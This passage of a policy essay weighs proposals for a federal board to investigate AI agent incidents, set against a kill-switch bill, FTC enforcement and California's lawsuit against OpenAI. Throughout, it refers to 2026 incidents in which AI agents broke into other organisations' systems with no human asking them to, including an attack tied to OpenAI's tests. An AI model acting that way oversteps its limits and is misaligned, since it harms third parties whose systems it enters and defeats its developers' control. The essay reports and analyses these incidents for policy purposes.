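An auditor usually checks a company against a set of rules, while an investigator starts from something that went wrong and may find that the rules were inadequate. For example, Chinese hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email even though the government's FedRAMP programme had approved Microsoft's cloud services for federal use. But audits could make a board's work easier, because they would leave an outside record of the developer's safeguards before the incident.

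The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would supply some of what Markey's bill seems to lack. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes its terms. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Developers would have to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights and data on its activity.

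This is close to the evidence an investigator would need to run the model again, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face attack. But the bill would give the reports and evidence to a department that could order a shutdown, and a company might be less candid with that department than with a no-fault board. Congress could keep the duty to preserve evidence and give the board access to that evidence.

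The bill also has a gap in coverage. According to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million in computing resources to develop. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover OpenAI, but probably not a small firm that ran tests for it and held some of the relevant records.

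The text published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up an AI Risk Board. The Secretary, the heads of NIST and CISA, and others would each pick one or more members. Such a board could advise on risks before a release, but it would be a poor investigator of an incident that testing had failed to prevent, because agencies involved in testing and security would have chosen its members.

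### The case for using existing laws

The best recent statement of the arguments against new institutions came at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2 (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that the country already had laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers, and he wanted to know where they were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones. White reports that he was worried about duplication (*US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

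He also asked how effective a rule would be if it took two or three years to write, since the technology would probably look entirely different by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions" because people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords, set the goals and supervised the runs. He argued that the law could require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they did not. He wanted the FTC to investigate AI developers' security under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

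Unauthorized access is the weakest of Burlison's examples, because the main federal computer-crime law requires intent. In many of the 2026 cases, no human asked the agent to break into anything or suggested it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing that law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' attacks. This would close the gap but could make investigations harder, since an engineer who fears prosecution has reason to stay silent.

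Chilson's proposal is stronger. The FTC can demand documents, and its data-security settlements commonly last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. No review board has had comparable power over a company. The CSRB found that an FTC warning had probably pushed companies to fix the Log4j flaw. But the FTC generally has to show substantial injury to consumers before it can call a practice unfair, and an agent's break-in at another business might not meet that test if no consumers were hurt. The FTC could still act if the developer had misled the public about its safeguards.

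Neither argument removes the need for someone to find out what happened. Burlison asked where existing laws fall short, and a good investigation is one of the few ways to answer him. If anyone had been able to establish who approved restarting OpenAI's tests on July 7 and what they knew, Congress would have a much better idea whether a duty of reasonable care would have changed the decision. His concern about slow rules also applies less to a board, because a law creating one need not specify any technology, though it would have to be broad enough to cover agents that work quite differently from today's.

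### Too many agencies already

A developer whose agent breaks into a federal website may already have to deal with the agency that owns the site, CISA, the FBI, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and a state attorney general. A new board would want many of the same records and some of the same engineers' time. If it started its investigation early, it could slow the people trying to stop the attack.

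This objection deserves more weight than supporters of a board usually give it, because overlap did damage in the Salt Typhoon case. The board should probably wait until the emergency is over before it interviews anyone, though it could order a company to preserve evidence on the first day. A time limit on the wait would prevent a long clean-up from postponing the review indefinitely. The board could also use records that other agencies had already collected, where the law allowed.

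The number of agencies is also slightly misleading. These agencies catch criminals, protect networks, enforce rules or set policy, but none has the job of publishing a full account of why an AI agent incident happened, including what the government did wrong. Computer security had the same gap before 2021, and the CSRB's report on Microsoft showed that another investigator could still find something new.

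Sometimes the problem is that the government has not put an existing law into effect. At the hearing, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology complained that CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reporting, was still not working. Without it, he said, the government might learn of private-sector incidents only "in some soda straw way". In January 2024 the technology industry's witness had asked senators to wait for CIRCIA's rules before giving the CSRB more power, and senators who did so would still have been waiting nearly three years later. The delay is also a problem for supporters of a board, because a law creating one could stall in the same way.

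In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, the summary of his testimony, Leiserson (2026) used three cyber incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the problems the country faces. That mixture gives some support to a board that covers more than AI.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit covers 80 incidents, so it may also reveal whether there was a pattern.

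A lawsuit can do things that a board cannot. California's lawyers can use the court's power to obtain internal messages and question employees under oath, including about the July 7 restart. If the state wins, the court can impose penalties or order changes, which a board can only recommend. People who think OpenAI was careless may reasonably regard a no-fault report as a poor substitute.

But a lawsuit is an unreliable way to inform the public. It may take years, most civil cases settle, and courts often let companies keep the evidence they hand over confidential. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, dropped its suit against SolarWinds in 2025, before a trial that might have tested both sides' accounts.

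California also has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. It has no particular reason to find out whether other developers make the same mistakes, or to examine the government's part. OpenAI's lawyers will probably discourage employees from speaking freely while the case continues, which would make a voluntary investigation like METR's harder to repeat. That difficulty strengthens the argument for a board with subpoena power.

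The country does not have to choose between the two. After a serious air crash, the NTSB investigates and the victims' families sue.

### Could a no-fault board shield companies?

A company could use a friendly investigation by the board to escape a hostile one. It might answer every hard question by saying it was waiting for the board's report, or it might volunteer its worst facts to the board so that regulators and plaintiffs could not use them. The second danger depends on what protections Congress grants to such disclosures, and industry showed how broad it wanted those protections to be in the earlier dispute over subpoenas.

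A "no fault" review can still be harsh, as the CSRB's report on Microsoft showed. Without the board, the company would almost certainly have faced less scrutiny.

The risk is greater in one respect for AI developers, who could cite a finding that a model's behaviour was unpredictable, and that every developer had the same problem, as evidence in court that they had taken reasonable care. Sometimes they would be right to do so. Congress could limit the damage by barring both sides in a lawsuit from using the board's conclusions, as it does with the NTSB's, while leaving the company's original records available to the courts. Congress should also say explicitly that regulators need not wait for the board to finish before they act.

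At the December hearing, Democrats focused mainly on stricter duties for companies. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said developers could not call their models too unpredictable to control if they had left gaps in their own systems. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wanted mandatory testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. A board would complement these measures. The government can learn of an incident from a report, and evaluators with access may spot future problems, but somebody still has to establish why an incident occurred.

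### A duty to answer recommendations

Neither the CSRB nor the NTSB has had the power to order changes. The NTSB's advice has more effect partly because federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer it. The Secretary of Transportation must reply formally in writing within 90 days of receiving a safety recommendation from the NTSB, and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The reply must give a timetable if the department accepts and detailed reasons if it refuses. The public can read the replies.

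The Federal Aviation Administration usually writes the response to the NTSB's aviation recommendations. The NTSB then judges whether the response is acceptable and keeps the recommendation open until the agency has acted or the NTSB gives up on it. An official who rejects a recommendation has to put the reasons on record and defend them if the same kind of accident happens again.

In its July 2022 Log4j review, the CSRB asked NIST to help set up a group to study a confidential reporting system, and it is unclear whether the group ever met. The duty to respond within 90 days would have required NIST to accept or refuse by early October.

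Organizations that must answer a safety board's recommendations may still decline to act on them. The NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop trains in 1969, after a fatal collision in Connecticut. Railways did not finish installing them until the end of 2020, twelve years after Congress ordered them to. The NTSB's recommendations had not been enough on their own, but its long record of preventable crashes helped make the case for the law.

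A board for AI agents would face a further difficulty because much of its most important advice would be addressed to private developers. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to the NTSB's recommendations, but airlines and aircraft makers do not have to. Aviation can manage without such a requirement because the FAA can turn good recommendations into binding rules. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers.

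Congress could require large developers, perhaps defined by the same size threshold as in the Kill Switch Act, to respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 90 days. Developers could still refuse to follow them. Their lawyers would dislike the requirement because a written refusal could look very bad after a second incident. Many answers would probably be vague, but the board could publish its opinion of them and ask again, as the NTSB does. Microsoft promised to carry out all 16 of the CSRB's recommendations that applied to it without such a law, but a congressional committee was about to question its president. A developer that was no longer in the news would be under less pressure.

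The duty to reply would be easy to add to either bill. There is little good argument against imposing it on federal agencies, since writing a reply takes far less effort than the investigation that produced the advice.

### The bills' position in Congress

Neither board bill is known to have left committee by early December 2026. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), but the old Congress had a final session to finish first. The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled another hearing for December 10, on the country's readiness for a major incident involving advanced AI. The committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, including Rob Lee of the security company Dragos and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute.

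The election helps a proposal like Markey's, but not decisively. Trump, whose administration dismissed the members of the last board, would still have to sign the law unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him. He would also nominate the new board's members. Supporters may have a better chance if they attach a board to a large bill that has to pass, as Congress did with CIRCIA in 2022. The ROOT CAUSE Act has the advantage of bipartisan support, but it would need another Republican to take it up because Luttrell announced in 2025 that he would not run for re-election.

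Both bills will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless the current one passes them first. If they lapse, supporters would have to reintroduce them.
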